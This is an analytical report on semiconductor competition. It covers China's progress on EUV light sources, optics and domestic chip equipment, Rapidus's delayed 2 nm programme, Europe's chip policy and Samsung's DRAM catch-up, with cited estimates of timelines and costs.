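
The last column assumes that the Chinese collectors would work as well as ASML's did. This is uncertain, especially for Harbin, whose discharge source uses a different kind of collector. On that assumption, Langdao's source would allow little more than one wafer an hour, and Harbin's eight or nine.

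Langdao is working on a more powerful model, the FlintMicro, which has passed the proof-of-concept stage but will need a much stronger laser. The laser that Trumpf supplies exclusively to ASML weighs more than 17 tonnes and has hundreds of thousands of parts. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, said that the South Korean company Esol had also developed an EUV source and printed a pattern with it, but that this meant little for commercial chip production (Jo, 2026, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*).

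### Why the mirrors may take longer

A weak light source only slows a scanner down, while badly shaped mirrors make it print the wrong pattern. Engineers can also improve a source faster, because they can change the laser pulse and measure the result the same day. Zeiss says a mirror takes months to make. Its makers can correct only the errors they can measure, so they also need instruments accurate to about 0.1 nm. According to Heise's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system*, if an EUV mirror were as large as the Earth, its biggest bump would be the size of a toy car. Chinese suppliers reportedly cannot yet make mirrors that smooth.

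Poor mirror coatings would make the power shortage worse. If each of 11 mirrors reflected 65% of the light instead of 70%, 44% as much light would reach the wafer. The source would have to be more than twice as powerful to keep the same throughput.

Most of the known Chinese work on EUV optics comes from the Changchun institute. In March 2025 it advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers with doctorates, and research grants of up to 4 million yuan ($560,000). 王动 also lists collectors and mirror coatings from the institute and its affiliates among the components Langdao can get in China. Collectors are easier to make than the mirrors that project the pattern, because they only have to gather light, while the projection mirrors have to form an image accurate to a few nanometres or less.

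Even China's immersion scanners seem to depend on German optics. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Yuliangsheng's flagship machine uses lenses that Zeiss sells only to ASML. Yuliangsheng may have found them on the second-hand market, where older ASML machines regularly appear. EUV mirrors should be much harder to get second-hand. Chinese brokers quoted by 王动 estimate that optics account for 24 to 33% of a lithography machine's value and the light source for 15 to 20%, so even with a finished light source, China would still have to build most of the machine.

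### Masks and wafer stages

EUV masks need their own inspection machines, because inspection with longer wavelengths can miss a bump buried under the reflective coating. The most reliable method is to examine the mask with EUV light. An inspection machine images a tiny area at a time, so it needs a very bright source but not a very powerful one.

Chinese sources could therefore be useful for inspection before they are good enough for scanners. Discharge sources like Harbin's are usually used to check masks and to test how much gas photoresists release. Langdao lists the FlintNano's power and also its brightness, which makers of inspection machines would want to know. Gigaphoton, a Japanese company and the only other established supplier of complete EUV sources, also sells mainly for inspection and measurement. Langdao's estimate of three to five years may be realistic for an inspection source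 but too optimistic for one that can run a production scanner. Much less is public about Chinese work on masks.

The wafer stage in an EUV scanner has to work in a vacuum, where it cannot float on a cushion of air or lose heat to the air. The DUV scanner that SMEE sold to the government works in ordinary air, yet its overlay error of 15 nm is more than four times ASML's target for its first production EUV machine. Aishengna's immersion scanners need a much smaller overlay error to be useful for 7 nm chips. What its engineers learn about measuring and controlling the stage's position should also help with EUV.

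### Running for months

Langdao's light source ran continuously for 100 hours, or about four days, compared with at least 23 days for ASML's collectors by 2017. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, names long-term stability and power as Langdao's two main engineering challenges. The two are connected because a more powerful laser tends to throw more tin and fast ions at the collector. Langdao's laser has less than a twentieth of the power of the one ASML used in 2016, so the 100-hour run was a fairly gentle test.

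Gigaphoton got much further on both counts. *High-power LPP-EUV source for semiconductor HVM* (2022) describes a source with a laser of more than 25 kW, developed with Mitsubishi Electric, which produced up to 300 W in short runs. At around 125 W, the collector lost less than 0.15% of its reflectivity per billion pulses. A source firing 50,000 times a second reaches a billion pulses in less than six hours, so a loss of 0.15% per billion would reduce the collector's reflectivity by almost a fifth in a month.

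Gigaphoton's EUV light source has not gone into a production scanner. Nikon and Canon had abandoned EUV, and ASML owned Cymer, so it had no buyer. Chinese developers are in a better position because their government wants every part of the machine and Chinese fabs cannot buy EUV scanners from ASML. But they would have to train people to maintain the machines. Heise points out that ASML's engineers help customers install EUV scanners and maintain them regularly.

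### What the 2028 and 2030 dates would mean

The official target is for the prototype to make working chips by 2028, which is much easier than high-volume production. The project could report that it had met this target if SMIC or another fab made a working chip with a single layer printed by EUV and all the others printed on imported immersion scanners. Source power would hardly matter, because 50 minutes per wafer is fast enough for a demonstration. The optics would have to form a sharp image, and the stage would have to align it with the layers printed on other machines.

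At ASML's pace, China would have a full prototype scanner between 2027 and 2029. The official target is 2028, and the insiders' estimate is 2030. Even if either date proves right, commercial 5 nm chips might not arrive until the late 2030s. The Korean experts Jo interviewed doubt that China will have a viable EUV machine within a decade.

Langdao's estimate allows a rough check on the more hopeful dates. It would have a source ready for production scanners in three to five years, between 2029 and 2031. Chipmakers sold their first EUV products three years after ASML's source was good enough. With the same delay, Chinese EUV chips would go on sale between 2032 and 2034, but only if the mirrors, masks and stages were ready by the time the source was.

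## The suppliers behind a leading-edge factory

Even with a finished EUV scanner, a Chinese production line would need well over a hundred other kinds of machine. Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and opportunities for semiconductor equipment facing 15th Five-Year Plan*, count about 190 kinds. A 28 nm line needs about 120 of them and a 14 nm line about 140. Each generation adds 10 to 20%, so a 7 nm line would need roughly 155 to 170. Chinese companies now make equipment in almost every category, but mostly for older nodes.

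### What a fab buys

Besides the tools that deposit, etch and polish films, a fab needs ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts. Cleaning machines remove particles and leftover resist. Metrology tools measure the patterns and detect defects. Chip designers and fabs also need design software, which turns a circuit into mask patterns and calculates the corrections needed for the patterns to print properly.

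| Input | Leading foreign suppliers | Chinese suppliers | Chinese position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Etching | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | AMEC, Naura | 11% of world sales (dry etching, 2024) |
| Deposition | Applied Materials, Lam Research | Naura, Piotech | 7% of world sales (2024) |
| Ion implantation | Applied Materials, Axcelis | Shuoke Zhongkexin, Naura | 13% of the Chinese market (2025) |
| Cleaning and resist removal | Screen, Tokyo Electron | Naura, ACM Research | About half of the Chinese market |
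| Metrology | KLA, Hitachi High-Tech | Skyverse, Jingce | 10 to 25% of the Chinese market (2025) |
| Masks | Tekscend, DNP, Photronics | SMIC's own mask shop | No public figures for advanced masks |
| Photoresist | JSR, TOK, Shin-Etsu | Nata, Kehua | About 10% of the Chinese market (2024) |
| Pure chemicals | Shin-Etsu and other Japanese firms | Many small producers | Behind Japan in the purest grades |
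| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens | Empyrean | Over 100 developers, mostly small |

The world shares come from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which also found that China had under 1% of the market for atomic layer deposition. This process builds films one layer of atoms at a time and matters most for the newest transistors.

In September 2026 China began to demand deposits of up to 99.2% from importers of Japanese dichlorosilane, a chemical that fabs use to form thin films. *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against its exports* (Chan and Yamaguchi, 2026) reports that Beijing accused Japanese exporters of dumping, and that Japan leads in the ultrapure grade that chips require. The measure protects Chinese producers, but it raises the price of a chemical that China's advanced fabs may be unable to get at home.

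### What the localization rates measure

The most quoted localization rates come from the China Semiconductor Industry Association, which puts the domestic share of equipment at 35% in 2025, up from 25% a year earlier and above the government's 30% target. *China Semicap* (Lin, Rasgon and colleagues, 2026), a report for Bernstein, gives much lower figures.

| Equipment | Industry association, 2025 | Bernstein, 2025 |
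|---|---|---|
| All | 35% | 21% |
| Etching | Over 40% | 31% |
| Deposition | Over 40% | 27% |
| Metrology | 25% | 10% |
| Lithography | 18% | Among the lowest |

Yole Group's *China’s semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase* gives 23.2%, close to Bernstein's figure. The association may be counting more kinds of equipment. Ye and colleagues put Chinese toolmakers' total sales in 2024 at 85.3 billion yuan (about $12 billion). That is 24% of the $49.5 billion China spent on wafer equipment that year, almost the same as the association's rate. But the sales total probably includes exports and machines for packaging and testing. Bernstein's rate for 2024, which covers only wafer equipment, was 16%.

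All these averages mix old and new production lines, and most domestic lithography tools are used on old lines or in packaging. Tom's Hardware puts ASML's share of the world market for immersion scanners at 98.7%, so the domestic share of scanners on a 7 nm line must be close to zero.

China looks much better placed in etching, but its advanced fabs still buy foreign etchers. Lin and colleagues found that Lam Research's revenue in China rose by 36% in 2025, while that of Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron fell. They attribute the rise mainly to new capacity for advanced logic chips, where Lam is strong and export rules still allow most dry etching tools.

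A Chinese machine may also contain imported parts. Ye and colleagues list power supplies, vacuum pumps, flow meters and seals among the components that Chinese suppliers struggle to make well enough, so Aishengna's reliance on Japanese parts for its scanners is not unusual.

### Naura, AMEC, SiCarrier and the purchasing rule

Naura, a state-backed company in Beijing, has the widest range of products. It makes etchers, deposition tools, furnaces and cleaning machines, and in 2025 it sold its first ion implanters. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Naura was testing etchers on SMIC's 7 nm line, soon after its tools had succeeded at 14 nm. Naura had also learned to make electrostatic chucks, which hold the wafer in place, to replace worn ones in Lam machines that Lam could no longer service.

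*External challenges catalyzing semiconductor supply chain self-sufficiency* (Ma, 2026) cites a ranking that made Naura the world's fifth-largest toolmaker in 2025, ahead of KLA. The ranking used estimates and seems to place Naura too high. Naura's revenue was about $4 billion in the first nine months of 2025, while KLA's is about $12 billion a year.

AMEC has a narrower product range but stronger technology. Its etchers for 5 nm chips were in validation at TSMC in January 2026 (van Gerven, *China's chip industry uses 35 percent domestically sourced equipment*, 2026). TSMC can buy any etcher it wants, so its interest is stronger evidence of quality than a sale to SMIC would be. By June 2026, AMEC had more than 8,800 process chambers on over 220 production lines (China Daily, *AMEC targets global expansion, eyes 60% coverage of high-end semiconductor equipment*, 2026). But AMEC said in 2025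 that it covered only 30% of equipment categories, and it expects that reaching 60% with its partners will take five to ten years.

SiCarrier, Yuliangsheng's Huawei-backed affiliate, is harder to judge. It was founded in 2021 and showed about 30 tools at a Shanghai trade fair in March 2025, including etching, deposition and metrology machines. Tom's Hardware reports orders of more than 10 billion yuan ($1.5 billion), but no fab has published results from SiCarrier's tools.

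All three benefit from an unpublished Chinese government rule that at least half the equipment for new capacity must be Chinese. Reuters learned from people in the industry that officials usually reject applications that fall short and eventually want fabs to use only domestic equipment. Since lithography takes nearly a quarter of equipment spending, a fab that imported all its scanners would have to buy two-thirds of its other equipment from Chinese suppliers, a much larger share than they have now.

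Officials relax the rule for advanced lines because domestic suppliers do not yet make some of the tools those lines need. The rule therefore applies least strictly to the fabs that make AI chips. Yole Group forecasts a localization rate of only 39% in 2030, which suggests it expects many exemptions.

The Chinese government is also paying for development. The third phase of its national chip fund, Big Fund III, started in 2024 with 344 billion yuan ($49 billion). Tom's Hardware reports that the fund is shifting money towards lithography and design software, where Chinese firms are weakest.

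### Photoresist

At the 5 nm node, the narrowest lines are about 15 nm wide. A resist has to reproduce them from very little light, so most advanced resists multiply the effect of each photon. The light releases an acid, and when the fab bakes the wafer, each acid molecule triggers many reactions that make the surrounding polymer soluble.

The acid also spreads by a few nanometres while it works, which blurs the edges of the lines. Limiting the spread makes the resist need more light, which slows the scanner. The film must be thin enough that its narrow ridges don't fall over as they dry, but thick enough to survive until the etch is finished. Metal impurities must stay below about one part per billion.

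TSMC uses EUV resist for the finest layers of its 5 nm chips. If SMIC reached the same density without EUV, it would need ArF resist, the type made for 193 nm light. Japanese companies dominate the supply of both. Tom's Hardware reports that JSR, TOK and Shin-Etsu make nearly 85% of the world's EUV resist. TOK began developing resists in 1962, according to Mizuho Bank.

TrendForce (2026) reports that China meets just over 20% of its own demand for the oldest types of resist, which are used in power chips and LEDs. Nata, one of the first Chinese companies to sell ArF resist, earned little more than 10 million yuan ($1.4 million) from it in 2024, about a tenth of what the government paid for a single SMEE scanner.

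The main obstacle for a new resist supplier is the work and risk of switching, rather than money. A fab tunes its exposure dose, baking times, mask corrections and etching to a particular resist. To switch, it must repeat much of that work and then run the same slow trials on finished chips that a new scanner needs. The possible savings are also small compared with the value of the wafers at risk. In 2019 a faulty batch of resist spoiled so many wafers that TSMC expected to lose about $550 million in revenue that quarter.

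South Korea still depends on Japan for leading-edge materials, despite more favourable conditions than China's. Korean suppliers had Samsung and SK Hynix as customers, both with EUV scanners. After Japan restricted exports in 2019, Korean firms replaced many general-purpose Japanese materials, but Digital Today describes renewed reliance on Japanese suppliers at the leading edge. Chinese firms can test small samples of EUV resist in a laboratory, but they cannot find out how it behaves in production until China has a working EUV scanner.

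### Metrology

A 5 nm fab has to measure line widths and overlay to a fraction of a nanometre and find defects perhaps 10 nm across. An electron microscope can resolve defects that small, but it is slow. At one pixel per 10 nm square, a 300 mm wafer has about 700 trillion pixels. A microscope that recorded 100 million pixels a second would take 82 days to scan it.

Fabs therefore use optical machines to search most of the wafer and electron microscopes to examine suspicious spots. The optical machine cannot resolve defects this small, but it can detect the slight change they cause in the scattered light, usually by comparing one chip with its neighbours. Software then has to separate real defects from harmless variation. This takes a bright light source, very sensitive detectors and a great deal of experience with real defects.

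KLA, an American company, leads the market for metrology and inspection tools and supplies every leading-edge chipmaker. Skyverse and Jingce learn mainly from Chinese fabs, few of which make advanced chips. Lin and colleagues found that Chinese sales of these tools grew by 63% in 2025 but reached only 10% of the market. Yole Group reports that Chinese fabs still depend on foreign vendors for high-end metrology and inspection.

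Replacing a metrology tool is also unusually risky. Metrology should catch a fault in a deposition tool, but if the metrology tool itself is wrong, engineers may scrap good wafers or spend weeks adjusting a machine that works. A cautious fab will run a new metrology tool beside its KLA machine for a long time, so it will still need the KLA machine during the switch. Poor metrology would also slow the development of every other domestic tool, including scanners, because toolmakers could not measure their own errors accurately.

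### Whether the gaps can close at the same time

Because wafers repeat the same steps many times, a fab that runs out of one essential material soon has unfinished wafers waiting throughout the line. Photoresist is especially hard to stockpile because advanced types keep for only three to six months. TrendForce cites a report that a temporary halt in Shin-Etsu's deliveries in 2021 cut SMIC's efficiency by around 20%.

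Different companies can develop the missing products in parallel, as they already do in China, so the time needed depends on the slowest product. The wait can still be long when many products are missing. If a production line lacked ten products, and each independently had a 90% chance of being ready by 2030, the chance that all ten would be ready by then would be about 35%.

Testing is harder to do in parallel. If a fab installs several new tools at once and the yield falls, engineers cannot easily tell which one caused the drop. If each of five tools ruined 3% of the chips that would otherwise be good, together they would ruin 14%. Nikkei Asia found that SMIC and the memory-chip maker CXMT had suffered significant yield losses from domestic equipment. They continued the trials anyway, and Chinese fabs now give local toolmakers the settings and data from their foreign machines to speed up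 the work.

Most of these gaps should close before the gap in EUV lithography. China can still import many of the other tools and has stockpiled them, so it can make its first EUV chips before it has an all-Chinese line. EUV resist and mask inspection tools are more likely to add to the delay, because their makers need the scanner, or at least its light source, to finish their products.

### "Small, fragmented, and weak"

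The industry leaders who used that phrase in March 2026 included the heads of Naura, of the memory-chip maker YMTC and of Empyrean, China's leading design-software company. In *Building an independent and controllable integrated circuit industry system* (Wang, Bu and colleagues, 2026), they complain of duplicated work and say that fabs and suppliers have no good way to share the risk of trying new products. They counted over 180 companies making wafer equipment, according to TrendForce's *"China's ASML" by 2030?* (2026). Pan and Chen report that the leaders also named design software, silicon wafers and electronic gases as bottlenecks.

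Sales data suggest the opposite. Chinese toolmakers' sales grew fiftyfold between 2008 and 2024, or about 28% a year, according to Ye and colleagues. The industry also isn't fragmented in dry etching, where it has done best. AMEC and Naura account for 95% of Chinese firms' sales of dry etching tools in Lin and colleagues' data. Some of the growth came from a larger home market. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* notes that Chinese toolmakers grew quickly both before and after the export controls, while Chinese demand for equipment was soaring. They also took world market share from foreign rivals, according to CSET's figures.

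Both descriptions can be accurate, because a company can sell thousands of etchers for 28 nm lines without having one that SMIC trusts at 7 nm. The executives also had a reason to stress weakness, since they were asking for state money and for mergers in which a company as large as Naura would probably be a buyer.

Their targets for 2030 are modest. According to heise online's *Lithography systems*, they are to consolidate 28 nm production, stabilise 14 nm production and start trials of an all-Chinese 7 nm line. SMIC has made 14 nm chips since 2019, so the 14 nm target presumably refers to lines with mostly domestic equipment. The plan also aims to raise self-sufficiency in chips from 33% in 2024 to 80%, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Targets 80% Chip Self-Sufficiency by 2030, Eyes Domestic 7nm Line* (2026), but older chips count towards that figure.

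China has missed such targets before. Its 2015 roadmap called for domestic suppliers to provide half of all 90 nm lithography machines before 2020, but SMEE's 90 nm scanner never achieved sustained sales. If the 7 nm trials start by 2030, they will come 12 years after TSMC began 7 nm production.

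## Rapidus and Europe: newcomers that can buy the tools

Rapidus can buy the scanners, etchers, resists and metrology tools that Chinese companies are still trying to make. It had an ASML EUV scanner running within three years of its founding, so most of the time it needs after that will go to learning to make chips. Europe has the same access to tools, but no European company is attempting leading-edge production.

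### From IBM's laboratory to Hokkaido

Eight Japanese companies, including Toyota, Sony and SoftBank, founded Rapidus in August 2022. The most advanced logic chips (chips that compute rather than store data) then made in Japan were at about 40 nm, so few engineers in the country had recent experience of anything finer. That December, Rapidus agreed with IBM to use the 2 nm process that IBM had announced in 2021. IBM develops chip processes at a research centre in Albany, New York, but it gave up its own chip factories in 2015 and has never mass-produced chips with the 2 nm process. Rapidus therefore got a process that worked in a laboratory, without a record of faults and fixes from mass production.

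The process uses gate-all-around transistors. In the fin transistors that SMIC makes, the gate, which switches the current on and off, covers three sides of a ridge of silicon. In the newer design, the gate surrounds several thin, stacked sheets of silicon, which reduces leakage. To make these transistors, the fab grows alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium, etches away the silicon-germanium without damaging the silicon sheets, and fills the gaps with insulator and metal.

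Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (2026) reports that Rapidus sent more than 150 engineers to Albany in 2023 and 2024 to learn the process. About 80 of them later transferred the process to the company's factory in Chitose, Hokkaido.

| Step | Date | Months after founding |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with IBM | December 2022 | 4 |
| Construction starts in Chitose | September 2023 | 13 |
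| ASML delivers an EUV scanner | December 2024 | 28 |
| First EUV exposure, pilot line starts | April 2025 | 32 |
| First working transistors | July 2025 | 35 |
| Working memory cells | Due summer 2026, not achieved by November | More than 51 |
| First standard chips (planned) | October 2027 to March 2028 | 62–67 |
| AI chips in volume (planned) | April 2028 to March 2029, or later | 68–79 or more |

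Rapidus plans to take 49 to 54 months from breaking ground to its first standard chips. TSMC took 32 months to start mass production at its first plant in Kumamoto, in southern Japan, where it broke ground in April 2022 and used older processes that it already ran in Taiwan. A 2 nm plant is harder to build and equip, but Rapidus probably needs most of the extra year and a half to learn the process, on top of the time it had already spent on that in Albany.

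### Transistors that work and memory cells that do not

When Rapidus announced its first 2 nm prototype in July 2025, its president, Atsuyoshi Koike, did not disclose how many of the chips worked, according to Bloomberg's *Japan Inches Toward AI Goals With Rapidus' First Chip Prototype* (2025). Sixteen months later, people familiar with the project said Rapidus still could not make usable SRAM, the fast memory built into every processor. 东方财富网's *日本芯片初创Rapidus或无法如期量产 关键SRAM技术未能取得突破* (2026) reports that the company had needed stable SRAM by the summer to stay on schedule and was at least several months behind. Dust and particles in the clean room had also caused problems.

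An SRAM cell usually stores one bit in six transistors. They are among the smallest on the chip and have to match each other closely, or the cell loses its bit when the processor reads it. A processor with 32 megabytes of SRAM needs about 270 million cells. If one cell in a billion failed, 76% of those processors would have no bad cells. If one in 100 million failed, only 7% would. Designers include spare cells to replace a few bad ones, but making a working memory is still much harder than making a working transistor, as Shilov (2026) also says in *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node*.

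Fabs also use SRAM to find defects. Because the cells form a regular grid, engineers can tell from a failed bit exactly where to look. TSMC said in 2024 that the average yield of its 2 nm test memory had risen from about 35% in April 2023 to about 70% in March 2024. It began volume production in the last quarter of 2025, at least 30 months after the 35% figure. If Rapidus reached 35% in early 2027 and then improved as fast as TSMC did, it would be ready for volume production in the second half of 2029.

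Rapidus hopes to learn faster by processing every wafer individually and collecting data on each one, whereas most fabs process wafers in batches for some steps. *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (van Gerven, 2025) reports that the company promises to make a chip in 50 days instead of the usual 120, and in 15 days for urgent orders. At 50 days, engineers could see the results of about seven successive changes a year instead of three. That speed would have allowed nine or ten rounds between July 2025 and November 2026, but Rapidus did not produce working SRAM in that time. Either the pilot line runs more slowly than planned, or the number of rounds is not the main limit on progress.

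The SRAM report depends on anonymous sources, and Rapidus has published no yield or defect figures that would confirm or refute it. In September 2026, a panel of outside experts commissioned by a government agency found that development was making progress. In October, Rapidus's chairman said that mass production was on schedule. Even the anonymous sources thought that Rapidus might eventually succeed, perhaps after a delay of several years.

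### The postponement of AI chips

On 3 December 2026 Nikkei reported that Rapidus had postponed its most valuable products. Rapidus still plans to start making standard chips for cars and robots in the second half of fiscal 2027, which ends in March 2028. Chips for AI data centres will follow in fiscal 2028 or later. A spokesperson said that Rapidus had given up on having one design kit that met every customer's needs before production began, according to البيان's *«رابيدوس» اليابانية تؤجل إنتاج بعض رقائقها المتقدمة إلى 2029* (2026).

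A process design kit contains the rules and transistor models that customers need to design a chip for a particular process. *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028* (Faisal, 2026) gives the start of 2027 as the earliest date for Rapidus's standard kit and about 2028 for its high-performance kit. A large chip commonly takes a year or two to design, so AI chips designed with the final high-performance kit would reach volume production in 2029 or 2030. This agrees with the estimate based on TSMC's SRAM yields.

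Rapidus blames the delay to its AI chips on customers who keep raising their requirements. That is plausible, and 凤凰网 notes that TSMC also starts each generation with easier products. But the same article describes problems with stable production and slow progress on memory cells, which would have delayed the AI chips anyway. The standard chips will probably come in small volumes at first, so Rapidus could meet its 2027 target without making many chips that an AI company would buy.

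### Rapidus's schedule and TSMC's

TSMC now starts production on a new node about every three years, with 3 nm at the end of 2022 and 2 nm at the end of 2025. Each node takes longer than that to develop, so TSMC works on several at once. It started research on 2 nm in 2019, more than six years before production, which fits C.C. Wei's range of five to seven years for a new node.

Rapidus originally allowed itself a little over five years from its founding, at the fast end of Wei's range. TSMC began its 2 nm work with 7 nm in production and 5 nm nearly ready, and with thousands of engineers who had brought earlier nodes to high yields. Rapidus had IBM's research, which should have saved it several years of choosing materials and transistor designs, but that is unlikely to make up for TSMC's other advantages.

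Rapidus's later targets are even more ambitious. It wants to mass-produce 1.4 nm chips around 2029, and its chief technology officer, Kazunari Ishimaru, aims to be only six months behind TSMC at 1 nm, according to TrendForce. Its 2 nm AI chips are now due in fiscal 2028 or later, so it would have to move to the next node in about a year, while TSMC is taking about three. At 2 nm, Rapidus is already more than two years behind TSMC for standard chips and will probably be three or four years behind for AI chips.

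### Customers, staff and money

Koike said in February 2026 that Rapidus was talking to more than 60 companies and had given about ten of them preliminary prices. As of July, none had signed a volume order. Reuters' *Japan's Rapidus in talks with Apple, Google to mass-produce chips, Nikkei reports* shows that Rapidus was already seeking large buyers by April 2025. A chip designed for one foundry's process needs extensive redesign before another foundry can make it, so few customers will risk a whole product on a company with no track record before they see its yields.

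Rapidus also needs orders to bring down its cost per wafer. It plans to process about 6,000 wafers a month at first and 25,000 within a year. Tom's Hardware puts the investment needed for stable 2 nm production at about ¥5 trillion ($32 billion). To recover that over five years, Rapidus would need to earn about $88,000 per wafer at the lower volume or $21,000 at the higher one, on top of running costs. TSMC reportedly charges about $30,000 for a finished 2 nm wafer.

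The Japanese state has covered most of the bill. It had provided ¥2.6 trillion by June 2026, according to TechNews' *Rapidus 拚量產晶片，日本政府加碼投資* (2026), and plans to bring the total to ¥2.9 trillion ($18 billion). Rapidus hopes to raise another ¥1 trillion from private investors, though 32 companies contributed only ¥168 billion in the February 2026 round. Even with the full amount, it would be about ¥1.1 trillion short of the ¥5 trillion. Chiang, in *Rapidus scales back US 2nm R&D early, raising timeline and funding concerns*, reports that the company had already cut back its American research because it was short of money and time.

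I would expect Tokyo to keep paying, since the economy minister promised support until Rapidus can finance itself.

The Japanese government also holds a golden share in Rapidus that lets it veto major decisions, so any AI chips the company makes will come from a factory that a US ally controls.

With more money, Rapidus could buy extra tools and test wafers, but it could not hire engineers who have already brought a 2 nm process to high yield, since nearly all of them work for TSMC, Samsung or Intel. SMIC had Liang Mong Song, who had done similar work at two leading chipmakers, while Rapidus learned from a research laboratory. Rapidus is therefore limited first by the time its staff need to gain that experience, and once the process works, it will be limited mainly by a lack of customers. AiSeek's *Rapidus risks missing its March 2028 mass-production target after SRAM setback* (2026) quotes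 an investor, Nori Chiou of White Oak Capital, who already considers filling the factory with orders the main problem.

### Samsung and Intel with the same machines

Samsung has used EUV in production for about as long as TSMC, and it was the first to make chips with gate-all-around transistors, in June 2022, more than three years before TSMC. But SemiAnalysis' *Clash of the Foundries* found that its early output was a single low-volume bitcoin-mining chip, smaller than 20 square millimetres and with no SRAM. Samsung did not sell a phone with its own gate-all-around processor until July 2025. It took one of the world's most experienced chipmakers three years to go from a simple gate-all-around chip to a phone processor, and Rapidus has not yet sold even a simple chip.

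Samsung's yields are still modest. Industry sources cited by TrendForce put its 2 nm yield at 55 to 60%, with a target of 70% by the end of the year. Samsung has delayed its 1.4 nm process from 2027 to 2029 to concentrate on raising the 2 nm yield. If the 55 to 60% figure is for phone chips of about 1 cm², the same defect density would leave only 3 to 5% of 6 cm² AI chips working.

Intel's troubles began before it used EUV. It planned to produce 10 nm chips in 2016 but did not make them in volume until 2019. Its 18A process reached production in 2025, and in October of that year its finance chief said yields were good enough to supply customers but too low for normal profits. TrendForce cites a report that the next process, 14A, has matched 18A's yields nearly a year early, so things may be improving. Even so, both companies fell behind TSMC despite having decades of experience, large budgets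 and the same scanners.

### Europe's missing chipmaker

Europe has ASML, Zeiss and imec, the Belgian research centre where chipmakers and toolmakers try out future processes. It also has a factory that uses EUV in volume, which Intel opened in Leixlip, Ireland, in 2023, but Intel developed the factory's process in the United States. No European company has a leading-edge process of its own, and imec's pilot line handles too few wafers for anyone to learn how to reach high yields. Imec also shares its knowledge with foreign partners, including Rapidus, which joined its core programme in 2023.

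The first European Chips Act, which came into force in September 2023, aimed to mobilise €43 billion of public and private money and raise the EU's share of world chip production to 20% by 2030. Because the market was growing fast, Europe would have had to roughly quadruple its chip output to double its share. In 2025 the European Court of Auditors called the target very unlikely to be met, citing the European Commission's own forecast that the share would rise only from 9.8% in 2022 to 11.7% in 2030. The target covers chips of every kind, so Europe could reach it without making any advanced ones.

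Intel's planned factory in Magdeburg was the main attempt to bring leading-edge chipmaking to Germany. Intel announced it in March 2022, and Germany later offered about €10 billion towards the €30 billion cost. Intel could have bought the scanners from ASML, but it was losing money and had few outside customers for its new processes, so it lacked the orders to fill the plant. It postponed the project in September 2024 and cancelled it in July 2025, before construction had begun.

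TSMC's joint venture in Dresden is going ahead because it has customers. Bosch, Infineon and NXP, which make chips for cars and industry, each own 10%. The plant should begin production by the end of 2027 and eventually process 40,000 wafers a month, at 28/22 nm and 16/12 nm. These older nodes don't need EUV, and they suit European buyers, who use far fewer leading-edge chips than Apple or Nvidia. The plant will give Europe a more secure chip supply and more trained staff, but little experience that applies to 2 nm.

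The European Commission proposed a second Chips Act in June 2026. The first took 19 months to become law, and at that pace the second would take effect around January 2028. If a leading-edge project started then and took Wei's five to seven years, it would reach large-scale output between 2033 and 2035. Europe would first have to find a company to run it. TSMC, Samsung or Intel could bring a finished process and shorten the wait, but Europe would still not have learned to develop the next node. A European start-up would face the same problems as Rapidus, with fewer potential customers nearby. Europe mainly lacks customers and a willing company, so more subsidy would help only if it attracted both.

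### How many years tool access saves

The earlier estimate for developing EUV with ample money and few dead ends is 12 to 14 years, excluding the work on chipmakers' own processes. Rapidus had its scanner 28 months after its founding, so buying one saves a complete beginner roughly 10 to 12 years. China would save less because it has already started developing EUV. At ASML's pace, China would ship its first production scanner between 2034 and 2036. If SMIC could buy one and install it in 2028, it would gain six to eight years.

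| Newcomer with EUV scanners | Years to complex chips in volume | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced chipmaker | 3–5 | Three years from adequate EUV machines to products (2016–2019); three years for Samsung's gate-all-around phone chip |
| Start-up with a licensed process | 7–8 | Rapidus, if its AI chips arrive in 2029 or 2030 |

The upper end of the range for an experienced chipmaker allows for delays like Intel's. The range for a start-up is based on a single company that has not finished, and could be too short if the SRAM problem lasts. A start-up without a licence like IBM's would need longer. Both ranges end when complex chips reach volume production, and Samsung's yields suggest that matching TSMC on large AI chips can take years more.

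## How memory-chip makers caught up, and which failed

Rapidus is only one unfinished case, but companies have been trying to catch up in memory chips for decades. Samsung has been the most successful. It started making DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones, in 1983 and led the world market nine years later. No newcomer since then has taken the lead, and several have failed.

### Samsung's nine years

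Samsung already had some experience making chips in 1983. It had bought half of a small company, Korea Semiconductor, in 1974 and the rest in 1980. The company's plant made simple circuits for televisions and kitchen appliances. *The Fab visualizations* argues that this plant mattered a good deal because it gave Samsung a few hundred trained workers and ten years' experience running a production line.

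Samsung bought the rest of what it needed. Okuyama (2014), a history of the chip industry, explains that Samsung's founder, Lee Byung-chul, did not want to lose time on basic research. The company licensed designs for 64K and 256K chips, which store about 64,000 and 256,000 bits, from the American company Micron, and production technology from Sharp in Japan. Asia Business Daily's *Lee Byung-chul's Final Battle, 64K DRAM Developed After 9 Years* reports that Samsung built its factory in six months, when two to three years was normal. Samsung produced its first 64K samples in December 1983 and began sales in 1984.

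| DRAM generation | Samsung's first working chips | Gap behind the leader |
|---|---|---|
| 64K | 1983 | About 4 years |
| 256K | 1984 | 2–3 years |
| 1M | 1986 | 1 year |
| 4M | 1988 | 6 months |
| 256M | 1994 | Ahead |

*Reducing the Time Gap at Samsung Semiconductor* (2009) gives the gaps from 1M onwards. It puts the 256K gap at two years, while *FAB / VOL. II* puts it at three. These figures probably understate Samsung's lag in the early years. The Korean research institute ETRI notes that American and Japanese companies had 4M prototypes by 1985, three years before Samsung's 4M chip, so the six-month gap must refer to a later stage of development. Even so, Samsung was clearly catching up. A DRAM generation lasted about three years, and Samsung was less than one generation behind by 1986 at the latest.

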